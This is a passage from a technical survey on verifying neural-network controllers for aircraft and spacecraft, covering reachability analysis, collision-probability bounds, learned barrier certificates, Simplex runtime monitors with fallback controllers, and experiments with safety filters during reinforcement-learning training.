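The collision-avoidance cases depend on assumptions about the pilot. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above a level intruder and is descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The requirement covers every response the pilot may choose. With up to three accelerations available each second, there can be as many as 59,049 sequences over the ten seconds. The tools instead assumed that the pilot always chose the middle acceleration or always chose the one that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the property holds under the first strategy and fails under the second. Even the second strategy may not be the worst case, because it picks the most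 dangerous acceleration at each moment, and another sequence might be more dangerous later. The cases that fail aren't near-collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

Apart from the pilot's choices, the only unknown disturbance in the benchmarks' equations is in the unicycle, a simple vehicle, and it is at most 0.0001. JuliaReach treats it as constant during each run, which is easier than allowing it to vary. None of the benchmarks includes sensor errors. An engineer can add them by widening the network's inputs in every period, but this loosens the bounds. If both readings in the spacecraft example could be wrong by 0.01, the range of commands would widen by 0.04, and each period would add 0.005 to the computed width in position and 0.02 in velocity, before any compounding.

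A refuted property and an unknown one call for different responses. To refute a property, CORA looks for a bad run by simulation, then recomputes it with rigorous bounds because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. A violation confirmed this way is real for the modelled system, so an engineer should change the controller, the property or the starting set. An unknown result may only mean that the bounds were too loose. JuliaReach's failed quadrotor run took less than ten seconds, so more time alone wouldn't have helped, and two other tools proved the same property. The docking controller has neither a safety proof nor a known violation from that starting set.

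### Bounding the probability of a collision

Reachability analysis also doesn't account for how likely a state is. Katz and colleagues point out that if the aircraft have enough freedom to manoeuvre, some sequence of accelerations will probably lead to a collision, and the system then counts as unsafe even if that sequence almost never occurs. In their 2021 study, they therefore used the method from the slippery-floor example to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision.

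Their model assigns probabilities to what each aircraft does. The intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The pilot responds to the previous second's advisory, which represents a short delay, and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. For a cell c of the state space, the bound is

P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max P(c′),

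where a ranges over every advisory that the network might give in c, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and c′ ranges over all the cells that this combination might lead to. Cells in the collision zone have P = 1.

Both maxima make the bound loose. If the network gives a dangerous advisory in one corner of a cell, the calculation uses that advisory for the whole cell. In the floor example, one move could end in cells with probabilities from 0.03 to 0.13, and the calculation uses 0.13. Over 40 one-second steps, these errors build up, as they did with the boxes.

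Smaller cells reduce both errors, and Katz and colleagues split only the cells where this matters most, those whose possible successors have very different probabilities. In a test with the intruder's vertical speed fixed at the outset, 340,000 cells gave an uninformative bound of 1. Splitting lowered the bound to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0305 with 8.9 million.

For the full problem, they proved that the probability is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst cell, the aircraft are about 660 feet apart vertically and both are descending fast, the upper one at about 100 feet per second and the lower one at about 78 feet per second. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

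Some of this probability comes from the pessimistic model of the pilot. For level flight, the bound stayed close to estimates from 1,000 simulations per starting point, and the original lookup table had only slightly lower probabilities than the network. Katz and colleagues expected more computing to tighten the bound further. The figure applies to an encounter that has already begun, so comparing it with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would require knowing how often such encounters occur. The figure also depends on the assumed probabilities, such as the pilot's 20 per cent error rate.

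### Learned certificates

All these calculations follow the vehicle step by step, so longer guarantees cost more. A certificate is a function of the state that implies something about the whole run if it satisfies certain conditions at each single step. The spacecraft's Lyapunov function V is one, and it shows that the state settles at the target. A barrier function B shows that the state stays safe. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. In a simple version, wherever B is at least zero, its rate of change satisfies

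B′ ≥ −kB

for some positive constant k. B may fall while it is large, but it can't fall through zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant.

Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a complicated plant, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the controller. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so a network verifier then checks them everywhere. Researchers add any counterexample and nearby points to the training data, then repeat the training and checking until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

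In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied this to a version of the docking task. A 12-kilogram spacecraft must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target without breaking the speed limit. Ordinary training wasn't reliable. One controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5 per cent of them.

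Their certificate combines the Lyapunov and barrier ideas. With the constants they chose, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state;
- V is at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state;
- from any state outside the goal with V at most 1, one step lowers V by at least 10⁻⁷.

V then stays at or below 1 until the spacecraft docks, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state on the way. Since V can't fall forever in a bounded region, the spacecraft must eventually dock.

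The verifier need only consider one step at a time, but certificates were still hard to find, even with a controller of two 20-neuron layers and a certificate network of two 30-neuron layers. Mandal and colleagues tried five square starting regions, extending from 1 to 5 metres either side of the target, with five attempts at each of up to 12 hours per attempt. The basic method succeeded once in 25 attempts, for the smallest region. They then fixed V in advance at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, so the network had to learn only the values in between. This worked for regions of up to 3 metres either side, but every attempt at 4 and 5 metres failed.

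They covered a larger region by building certificates in stages. Once a controller and certificate cover a small region, a new pair only has to bring the spacecraft from further out into that region, where the earlier controller takes over. With five stages, they covered 11 metres either side of the target in a little over nine hours. The failed attempts at 4 metres therefore showed only that training hadn't found one certificate for the whole region, not that docking from there was unsafe.

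This result has no time limit, whereas the competition's docking property covers 40 seconds, but the two aren't directly comparable. The competition starts between 70 and 106 metres away along each axis, and its tools must verify the controller without changing it, while Mandal and colleagues adjusted theirs until a proof succeeded. Their proof covers only the states at the discrete time steps, in a model without disturbances. "Eventually" may also be a long time. If V fell by 10⁻⁷ per step, it would need ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. Simulations are better evidence about docking time, and most of the larger controllers docked in 50 to 60 simulated steps on average.

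### Checking a certificate during operation

The computation needed to check a certificate over the whole state space becomes very large as the number of state variables grows. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) compares the number of grid points needed for a simple check. At 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional space needs 100 million points, while a single path through it needs on the order of 100. Nobody knows the path before the flight, but only a limited range of paths is possible over a short time ahead.

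The monitor observes the state at regular intervals, computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future, and checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller.

The monitor must warn early enough for the fail-safe response to finish. Suppose the monitor observes the state every 0.1 seconds and the response needs 2 seconds. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and its result has to remain valid for another 0.1 seconds while the next check runs, so each check must look 2.2 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes on time, a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for at least the next 2 seconds. The proof assumes that the computed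 region contains the path, which again depends on the plant model and the sensors.

The monitor reportedly detected violations with little overhead in a satellite-rendezvous case study. The method saves less work the further ahead the monitor must look. In the spacecraft example, if the monitor allows for any thrust between −1 and 1, the velocity can change by up to 0.5 in half a second, which leaves a fairly small region to check. In 2 seconds the velocity can change by up to 2, and the region covers the whole permitted square, so the monitor would have to check all of it. A larger region also makes false alarms more likely, because the certificate may fail at states the vehicle would never visit.

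## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

The spacecraft example uses the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor can switch control from the learned controller to a fallback. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan about upgrading control software safely while the plant keeps running.

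### One control cycle

In the version that Hobbs and colleagues give, each cycle has five steps:

1. Sensors measure the state x.
2. The learned controller proposes a command u, and the fallback computes its own command from the same state.
3. The monitor uses the plant model to predict the state that u would lead to.
4. If the predicted state is in the safe set S, the switch passes u on. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's command.
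5. The actuators carry out the command, and the cycle repeats.

The safety argument is an induction, as for the envelope, but it also requires that the fallback never takes the plant out of S. If the plant is in S now, the next state is also in S, either because the monitor has checked that the command u keeps the plant there or because the fallback stays inside S. The argument holds whether u comes from a neural network, a human or a random number generator.

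The engineer still has to trust the plant model, the sensors, the monitor, the switch and the fallback. These are usually much simpler than the network, but an error in any of them can invalidate the safety argument.

### A stored safe set or a simulated recovery

For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, the safe set has a formula, −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, which a monitor can evaluate almost instantly. Without such a formula, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state, as in the loiter-circle example, and check that it reaches a small set already proved safe without breaking a rule. In the braking example, this set can contain all states in which the vehicle is at rest or moving away from the obstacle.

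Suppose the vehicle is 8 metres from an obstacle, moving towards it at 3 metres per second, and the learned controller requests an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared for one second. The vehicle would then be 4.75 metres from the obstacle, moving at 3.5 metres per second. From there, the simulation applies full braking. The vehicle is 1.75 metres from the obstacle after one second of braking and 0.25 metres past it after two, so the monitor rejects the request.

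The formula gives the same result here because full braking is the best recovery available. In general, a simulation also rejects states from which some other manoeuvre would have worked. It checks only finitely many points along the path, so it does not strictly prove anything about the path between them. However, a simulation is easier to adapt, because if the vehicle takes on a heavier load, the engineer changes one number instead of recomputing a safe set.

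A real recovery also has to work against wind and modelling errors. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) gives a condition for this that concerns only the recovery mode, not the controller that normally flies the vehicle. Let L measure the distance from a reference path. The recovery mode shrinks L at a rate of at least γL, and disturbances can increase it at a rate of at most d, so

L′ ≤ −γL + d.

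If the disturbance d is at most γr, a vehicle that starts within r of the path stays within r, and its distance from the path, L, eventually settles at d/γ or less. With γ = 2 per second and r = 0.5 metres, the vehicle stays within r under disturbances of up to 1 metre per second. A disturbance of 0.4 metres per second leaves a lasting error of at most 0.2 metres.

### Switching or filtering

A switch can choose between only two commands. In the braking example, it replaces the request of 0.5 with full braking, −1. A filter instead outputs the permitted command closest to the request. The envelope in this state runs from −1 to about 0.14, so the filter outputs about 0.14.

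The filter interferes less but leaves a smaller safety margin. After a second of full braking, the vehicle could stop with 3.5 metres to spare. After a second at 0.14, it has no distance to spare, and the next command must be full braking. A filter that changes commands as little as possible therefore tends to bring the vehicle to the edge of the safe set, where the guarantee depends most heavily on an accurate model.

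Filters commonly use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. For the approaching vehicle, h = −2x₁ − x₂², which changes at the rate h′ = −2x₂(1 + u). The filter requires

h′ + kh ≥ 0

for some positive constant k. This is the same condition as for the learned barrier certificates, except that the command is now free. Among the commands that satisfy it, a small optimisation program picks the one closest to the request. A solution always exists inside the safe set, because full braking makes h′ zero.

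At x₁ = −8 and x₂ = 3, h is 7 and the condition becomes u ≤ 7k/6 − 1. With k = 1, the filter reduces the requested 0.5 to 0.17. With k = 0.5 it would brake at 0.42, and with k = 2 it would leave the request unchanged. A larger k makes the filter act later and more abruptly.

The condition applies at each instant, so it assumes the filter recalculates continuously. If the vehicle held the command of 0.17 for a whole second, it would then be 4.92 metres from the obstacle and need 5.01 metres to stop. The command u must also appear in h′. If h were the rule itself, −x₁, then h′ would be −x₂, which contains no u for the filter to adjust.

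*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) tested all four combinations of a safe set (stored or simulated) and an intervention method (switch or optimising filter). All four kept the spacecraft safe. The paper recommends a stored set wherever engineers can define one, because it is faster to check. It recommends switches when computing power is scarce, and filters for operational use, because filters interfere less and handle multiple constraints better.

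A filter can fail when its model is wrong, as it did in drone flights reported in *RAYA* (2026). A drone with a 3-gram attachment had to fly six figure-of-eight laps in the airflow from two fans. With barrier-function constraints built into its controller, it failed in all five flights, after an average of 1.2 laps, compared with 0.6 without the constraints. With *RAYA*'s method, which learns where and when to intervene, the drone completed all five flights, and another five with one motor weakened by 40 per cent. Ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

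### What delay costs

A sensor reading is already old when it arrives. The monitor runs at intervals and takes time to compute, and brakes take time to act. Suppose these delays add up to at most δ seconds and the monitor tests only the state. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates fully throughout the delay. The vehicle covers x₂δ + δ²/2 metres, reaches a speed of x₂ + δ and needs another (x₂ + δ)²/2 metres to stop. In total it needs

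x₂²/2 + 2δx₂ + δ²

metres, and the monitor must intervene while at least that much room remains.

| Total delay (s) | Distance needed at 3 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed 8 m from the obstacle (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.11 | 3.80 |
| 0.3 | 6.39 | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 3.06 |
| 1.0 | 11.50 | 2.24 |

The same formula can give a time limit. At 8 metres and 3 metres per second, the distance needed reaches 8 metres when δ is 0.54, so the fallback must take effect within 0.54 seconds. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) converts safe sets into time limits of this kind, and a scheduler switches controllers before the limit expires. The proof assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous, so an engineer would have to subtract the actuators' delay from the limit.

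The clearance must also allow for measurement errors. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) says that when one spacecraft approaches another, the clearance must cover errors in the estimated position and orientation, motion during sensing and computation, tracking error and braking distance. It also warns that the uncertainty a state estimator reports is not the hard bound on disturbances that the proof requires.

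Occasional delays can cause a failure. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) describes quadrotor simulations in which each command had to be ready within 20 milliseconds. In one run that ended in failure, only 13 of 178 calculations had missed the deadline. Engineers therefore need a bound on the worst delay, because an average is not enough. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Technical-Report*, automate proofs that the monitor samples often enough and that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a fixed time.

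### Fallbacks without a proof

The ordinary Simplex argument requires a fallback that has been proved safe in advance, and proving this is difficult for nonlinear plants. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, and the fallback only has to propose new ones.

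In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command. The fallback controller, which may itself be a neural network, extends it to a complete sequence of commands that brings the plant to a safe state. The monitor then checks whether the plant would satisfy every rule if it followed the sequence and then repeated the last command indefinitely. If so, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old sequence. The plant then receives the first command of the stored sequence.

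In the earlier example, the vehicle is 8 metres from the obstacle and moving at 3 metres per second. If the learned controller outputs 0, the fallback returns the sequence (0, −1, −1, −1, 0), which coasts for a second, brakes for three and stays at rest half a metre from the obstacle. The monitor accepts and stores this sequence, and the vehicle coasts to 5 metres from the obstacle. If the learned controller then outputs 0.5, no sequence beginning with that action can avoid the obstacle, so the monitor applies the rest of the stored sequence, (−1, −1, −1, 0). The vehicle stops safely even if both controllers fail at this moment.

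Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction, since the monitor only replaces one safe sequence with another. The proof assumes that the first stored sequence is safe, that the monitor's check is correct, and that the plant model includes every possible disturbance. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the monitor, but with it all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

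A fixed list of commands does not change in response to disturbances such as gusts, so the monitor has to check a set of possible paths that widens over time. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) instead uses a stored sequence of feedback laws, which respond to the current state and so help keep that set small.

### What a monitor can enforce

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor can trivially ensure safety by rejecting every new command. They therefore also prove transparency, which means that the learned controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

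Computer scientists draw a related distinction between safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, such as hitting the obstacle. Any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as reaching the depot. A vehicle that has circled for an hour may still reach the depot, so no finite observation can show a violation.

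Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a property, such a monitor must halt the program just before a violation becomes irreversible. The requirement "eventually reach the depot" has no such moment, and halting the program would prevent the vehicle from arriving.

"Reach the depot within ten minutes" is a safety property, because anyone can tell after ten minutes whether the vehicle has violated it. But halting the program doesn't stop the clock or an aircraft in mid-air, so a monitor for a physical plant needs another way to intervene. A proof that a fallback controller can always reach the depot within four minutes, from wherever the vehicle may be, would let the monitor enforce the ten-minute deadline by switching to the fallback before the sixth minute ends.

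### Proofs about the arrangement and its code

Slagel and colleagues, all at NASA's Langley Research Center, proved a general version of the Simplex argument in PVS, an interactive theorem prover. They describe both controllers in differential dynamic logic, the language of the train's envelope proof. M is the condition that the monitor tests, S is the safety property, and G is a handover condition from which the fallback is known to work. To prove that a particular system always satisfies S, an engineer has to show three things:

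- at the start, S holds, and so does M or G;
- while the learned controller runs under the monitor, S continues to hold, and whenever M fails, G holds;
- from any state that satisfies G, the fallback maintains S for as long as it runs.

The monitor samples at intervals of up to τ seconds, so the second condition has to cover everything the learned controller can do between samples. In the example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a limit. The proof treats the learned controller as a black box whose acceleration is positive and never exceeds A.

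If the limit is 8 metres ahead and A is 1, the vehicle can be moving at √8, or about 2.8, metres per second after 4 metres, and it then needs the other 4 metres to stop. Allowing for τ, the monitor must switch once the vehicle has passed

(√8 − τ)²/2 metres.

This gives 2.7 metres if the monitor samples every half second and 1.7 metres if every second. At 2.8 seconds, the interval used in the example, it gives zero, so the fallback takes over at the first check after the vehicle moves. Slagel and colleagues say they discovered the limit on τ through the proof. Their printed formula for the switching position works only for A = 1. For other values, τ should be replaced by Aτ and the result divided by A.

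The PVS proof concerns a mathematical description of the monitor, but the aircraft runs code. That code comes from Copilot, a language for writing monitors. An engineer describes conditions on streams of sensor values, and a compiler translates the description into C. NASA uses Copilot on experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains how a tool called CopilotVerifier checks each translation.

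One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heating on below 18 degrees. The description refers to an endless stream of readings, but the C program stores only five numbers and overwrites the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier proves that if the two correspond before a step and receive the same reading, they trigger the same actions and still correspond afterwards. It also proves either that neither version can crash or that both crash on exactly the same inputs.

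While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several errors in Copilot's compiler, all since corrected. For instance, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the language defined it as 0. A monitor that used this function could have behaved incorrectly in flight even if its source code was correct. The project took just under a year and reused existing analysis tools.

The proof covers an intermediate form of the compiled C program, so the final translation into the flight processor's instructions needs separate evidence. The proof also does not show that the engineer chose the right condition to monitor.

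### Monitors that estimate risk

Sometimes nobody can state a hard bound on what may happen. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) consider an aircraft about to land while vehicles move near the runway. The monitor has to estimate from noisy camera data the probability that a vehicle will come too close.

One runtime monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which assigns probabilities to moves between states that the monitor can't observe directly and to the observations that each state produces. The model stores a range for each probability instead of a single value, and for each sequence of observations, the monitor calculates the highest risk that those ranges allow. Suppose simulated runs suggest that a waiting truck enters the runway within ten seconds with a probability between 0.02 and 0.05. If the alarm threshold is 0.04, the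 monitor uses 0.05 and sounds the alarm, whereas a monitor using the midpoint, 0.035, would not sound it.

Skurka and colleagues prove that this monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations, if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. Calculating the risk takes polynomial time in the length of the observation sequence. Engineers must supply the possible states and transitions. The ranges narrow as more runs are observed, but a finite number of runs cannot guarantee that a range contains the true value.

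Conformal prediction needs no model of the plant. An engineer records how long the controller takes to recover in, say, 199 test runs and uses the 190th shortest time as a deadline. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the test runs, the controller recovers by the deadline with at least 95 per cent probability. The monitor can let the controller run until the deadline and treat any later recovery as a failure.

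*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated spacecraft whose controller adapts to actuator faults in flight. A simpler shield that switched to a safe mode and stayed there could block even a capable controller. When the shield used a conformal recovery deadline and a rule that accounts for adaptation, the controller kept control 94.5 per cent of the time, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

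This guarantee is much weaker than a proof. It allows one failure in twenty, averaged over all runs, and failures may be far more common for some kinds of fault. Establishing a deadline with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion test runs. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling old ones, which matters in practice. Shojaei's controller recovered from about 94 to 98 per cent of faults within the range covered in training, but a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent outside it.

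Repeated checks weaken statistical guarantees further. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) presents a filter whose confidence level applies to each check separately. If each check has an error probability of up to 0.001 and the filter runs ten times a second, the bound on the probability of at least one error in a minute is 0.6. Making later checks stricter limits the total error probability, but the filter then rejects more commands.

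*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a certificate's conditions still fit the observed motion. Its limit on false alarms applies to a whole episode, however often it checks. The standard way to get such a limit is to keep a running score that starts at 1 and is not expected to rise while the certificate is valid. If the certificate stays valid, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A low score doesn't show that the certificate is valid, because a rare violation may not have occurred yet.

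### When no safe fallback exists

A car can pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and some tasks have no safe fallback. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* gives the example of capturing a satellite. A robot that has already made contact can't simply brake, so engineers would need models of the contact and a validated way to recover from it.

A repeating path can often take the place of a stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft near another one in a circular orbit. With the right relative velocity, it drifts around its neighbour on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, without using its thrusters. If the ellipse is large enough, the spacecraft can stay on it without colliding, at least in the idealised model. Where neither a safe stop nor a safe repeating path exists, *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* offers a guarantee only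 for a limited time. The remaining option is to keep the learned controller out of situations from which it cannot return to safety, which may make the task impossible.

Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. An aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area may have to climb across the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that it may break the lesser rule. An integrated monitor can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it costs more to develop. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component its own switch and a contract that states what it may assume about the other components and what it must guarantee.

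### Shared faults

A monitor can't catch an error that it shares with the learned controller. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the fallback arrangement fails in one of every 10,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. But if both use a sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours and misleads them when it does, the rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times higher.

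Separate hardware removes some shared faults. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on their own processors so that they can't crash the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues add checks for missing signals and implausible readings, because a fallback that acts on a wrong attitude reading could fly an aircraft into the ground. Separate processors don't help if engineers trained the controller in the same simulation that the monitor uses for its predictions. If that simulation overestimates how well the brakes work, the controller brakes too late and the monitor fails to detect the error.

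### Frequent switching and false alarms

Near the edge of the safe set, a switch can alternate rapidly between the two controllers. If the learned controller in the braking example keeps requesting 0.5, the vehicle receives the commands −1, 0.5, −1 and −1 over the first four seconds. The safety argument still holds because it covers any order of switching, but the jumps wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

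One remedy is to use different thresholds for taking control and returning it. In the spacecraft example, the fallback could take over when V reaches 0.7 and hand back control when V falls below 0.4. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a release condition is met. An F-16's automatic ground-collision system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is on a clear path. Shojaei's results show the drawback of latching for too long. Filters avoid the jumps but require more computation.

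Frequent checks make false alarms harder to avoid. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks would raise one about every 28 hours. Lowering the monitor's sensitivity reduces false alarms but makes missed dangers more likely. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with lift doors, where reopening too often is better than closing on someone. An unnecessary manoeuvre in flight can itself be dangerous, so the same choice may not suit an aircraft.

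A false-alarm rate measured during development may not hold in operation. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, tuned to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, raised them in 26.5 per cent. Other alarms came so late that stopping the robot saved little time. *RESCUE* therefore argues for judging a monitor by what its interventions achieve as well as by how well it recognises failures.

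### Readings the monitor can't trust

The Simplex argument requires that the monitor has an accurate estimate of the plant's state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker controls some of the sensors. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 3 metres per second, and its two distance sensors read 15 metres and 5 metres. At 15 metres it can carry on, but at 5 it must brake almost fully. If either sensor could be the corrupted one, no calculation can determine which reading is right, so the monitor must either brake, perhaps needlessly, or risk a collision.

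A third sensor would resolve this if the attacker controls only one. When up to q sensors may be corrupted, two explanations of the same readings can involve different sets of q corrupted sensors. The monitor can rule one out only if the sensors outside both sets determine whether the plant is safe. Al-Eryani proves that this must hold after removing any 2q sensors, and that the condition is also sufficient when measurements are noise-free. The sensors only have to determine the quantities in the safety rule, not the whole state. If trusted sensors determine those quantities by themselves, any number of the others can be corrupted.

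When the condition fails, the monitor can track every state consistent with the readings and switch to the fallback controller if any of them is unsafe. This detects every danger that the assumptions allow for, but an attacker who can bring the plant near the boundary can trigger the fallback at will.

Working out the state from partly corrupted readings also takes time. Al-Eryani's monitor combines a series of samples to recover the state at the time of the first one. With ten samples taken 0.05 seconds apart, the recovered state is 0.45 seconds old. The vehicle at 8 metres and 3 metres per second has only 0.54 seconds, which leaves less than a tenth of a second for the monitor to decide and the brakes to act.

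## Experiments in simulation and on test beds

A monitor's safety proof does not establish how often the monitor will intervene or how much that will reduce performance. Researchers measure this by running the same task with and without the monitor. Zubyk (2026), in *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, simulates an aircraft flying between waypoints. The aircraft's controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and the training program adjusts it to collect more reward. Zubyk examines how a monitor affects safety compliance, mission success and computing load in normal and disturbed conditions.

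### Following a runway centreline

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies an uncrewed aircraft that taxies down a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the wing. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The network is therefore a sensor rather than a controller, but its errors still affect the steering.

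He and Schumann compared two networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line, and the other made large errors when the aircraft was far out on the opposite side. Both worked satisfactorily in complete runs down the runway, because the conventional controller tolerated the errors. The networks differed more when a patch of dirt covered part of the lens. The first was better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the second was less sensitive to the dirt's position.

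The monitor uses these results to choose between the networks, and it switches to a trusted fallback if neither is good enough. One example rule lets the monitor change networks only after the image has stayed blurred for ten seconds and the new network has been inactive for the past twenty. This prevents rapid alternation, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would roll 50 metres on blurred images before the change. In the 2024 journal version, He and Schumann report that the monitor and switch need minimal computing power compared with the network. The 2023 conference paper gives no violation or intervention rates. The choice of network is also based on simulated runs, so it has weaker support than a switch to a fallback with a safety proof.

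In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020), of Collins Aerospace, tests the monitors harder by using deliberately bad networks for the same task. One network was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, from inertial sensors and by conventional image processing, and could slow or halt the aircraft. In the examples shown, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

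Cofer also wanted to avoid needless stops on the runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft may not have to halt. The individual runs in the slides demonstrate that the arrangement can work, but the slides give no rates, so they do not show how often it stops an aircraft unnecessarily.

### Training under a filter

Engineers can also use a monitor or filter during training so that the controller doesn't crash while it learns, but the controller may then never learn to be safe by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured this risk by training 880 controllers, with ten random seeds for each setting. They tested each controller 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

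They had reason to be careful, because some comparisons in earlier studies of safe training favoured the safe method, for example by giving the ordinary method harder starting positions or by tuning only the safe one. They found this when they tried to replicate the studies from the original code, and once they corrected for it, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

The main task was spacecraft docking. A spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The table covers the two-dimensional version, with a controller trained using the PPO algorithm and a switch that uses a stored safe set. Each row averages 1,000 test runs in each condition.

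| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per run, filter on | Violations per run, filter off | Steps per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 | 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 | 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 703 |
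| Filter, its commands recorded as the controller's | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 | 18 |

Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent if its reward and success rate drop markedly without the filter. By that definition, the controllers in the third row were not dependent, since they docked almost as often without it. But without the filter they broke the speed limit in about two thirds of their steps, compared with about half for controllers trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Neither group's reward discouraged speeding, so neither learned to avoid it. Controllers trained with a penalty almost always obeyed the limit, but took about three times as long per run.

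Controllers clearly depended on the filter when it was a switch that simulates its fallback instead of using a stored set. Those trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92 per cent of runs with the filter and 34 per cent without it. For controllers trained with the penalty, the docking rate fell less, from 73 per cent with the filter to 46 per cent without it, and in three dimensions these controllers did as well without the filter as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" come to depend on the filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do.

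The other task, balancing a pendulum, was mostly too easy to show a difference. With the filter on, the pendulum stayed within its limits in all 8,000 test runs. With the filter off, seven of the eight groups of controllers together failed only once in 7,000 runs. The controllers in the eighth group had been trained on the filter's commands as if those commands were their own, and without the filter they kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 steps.

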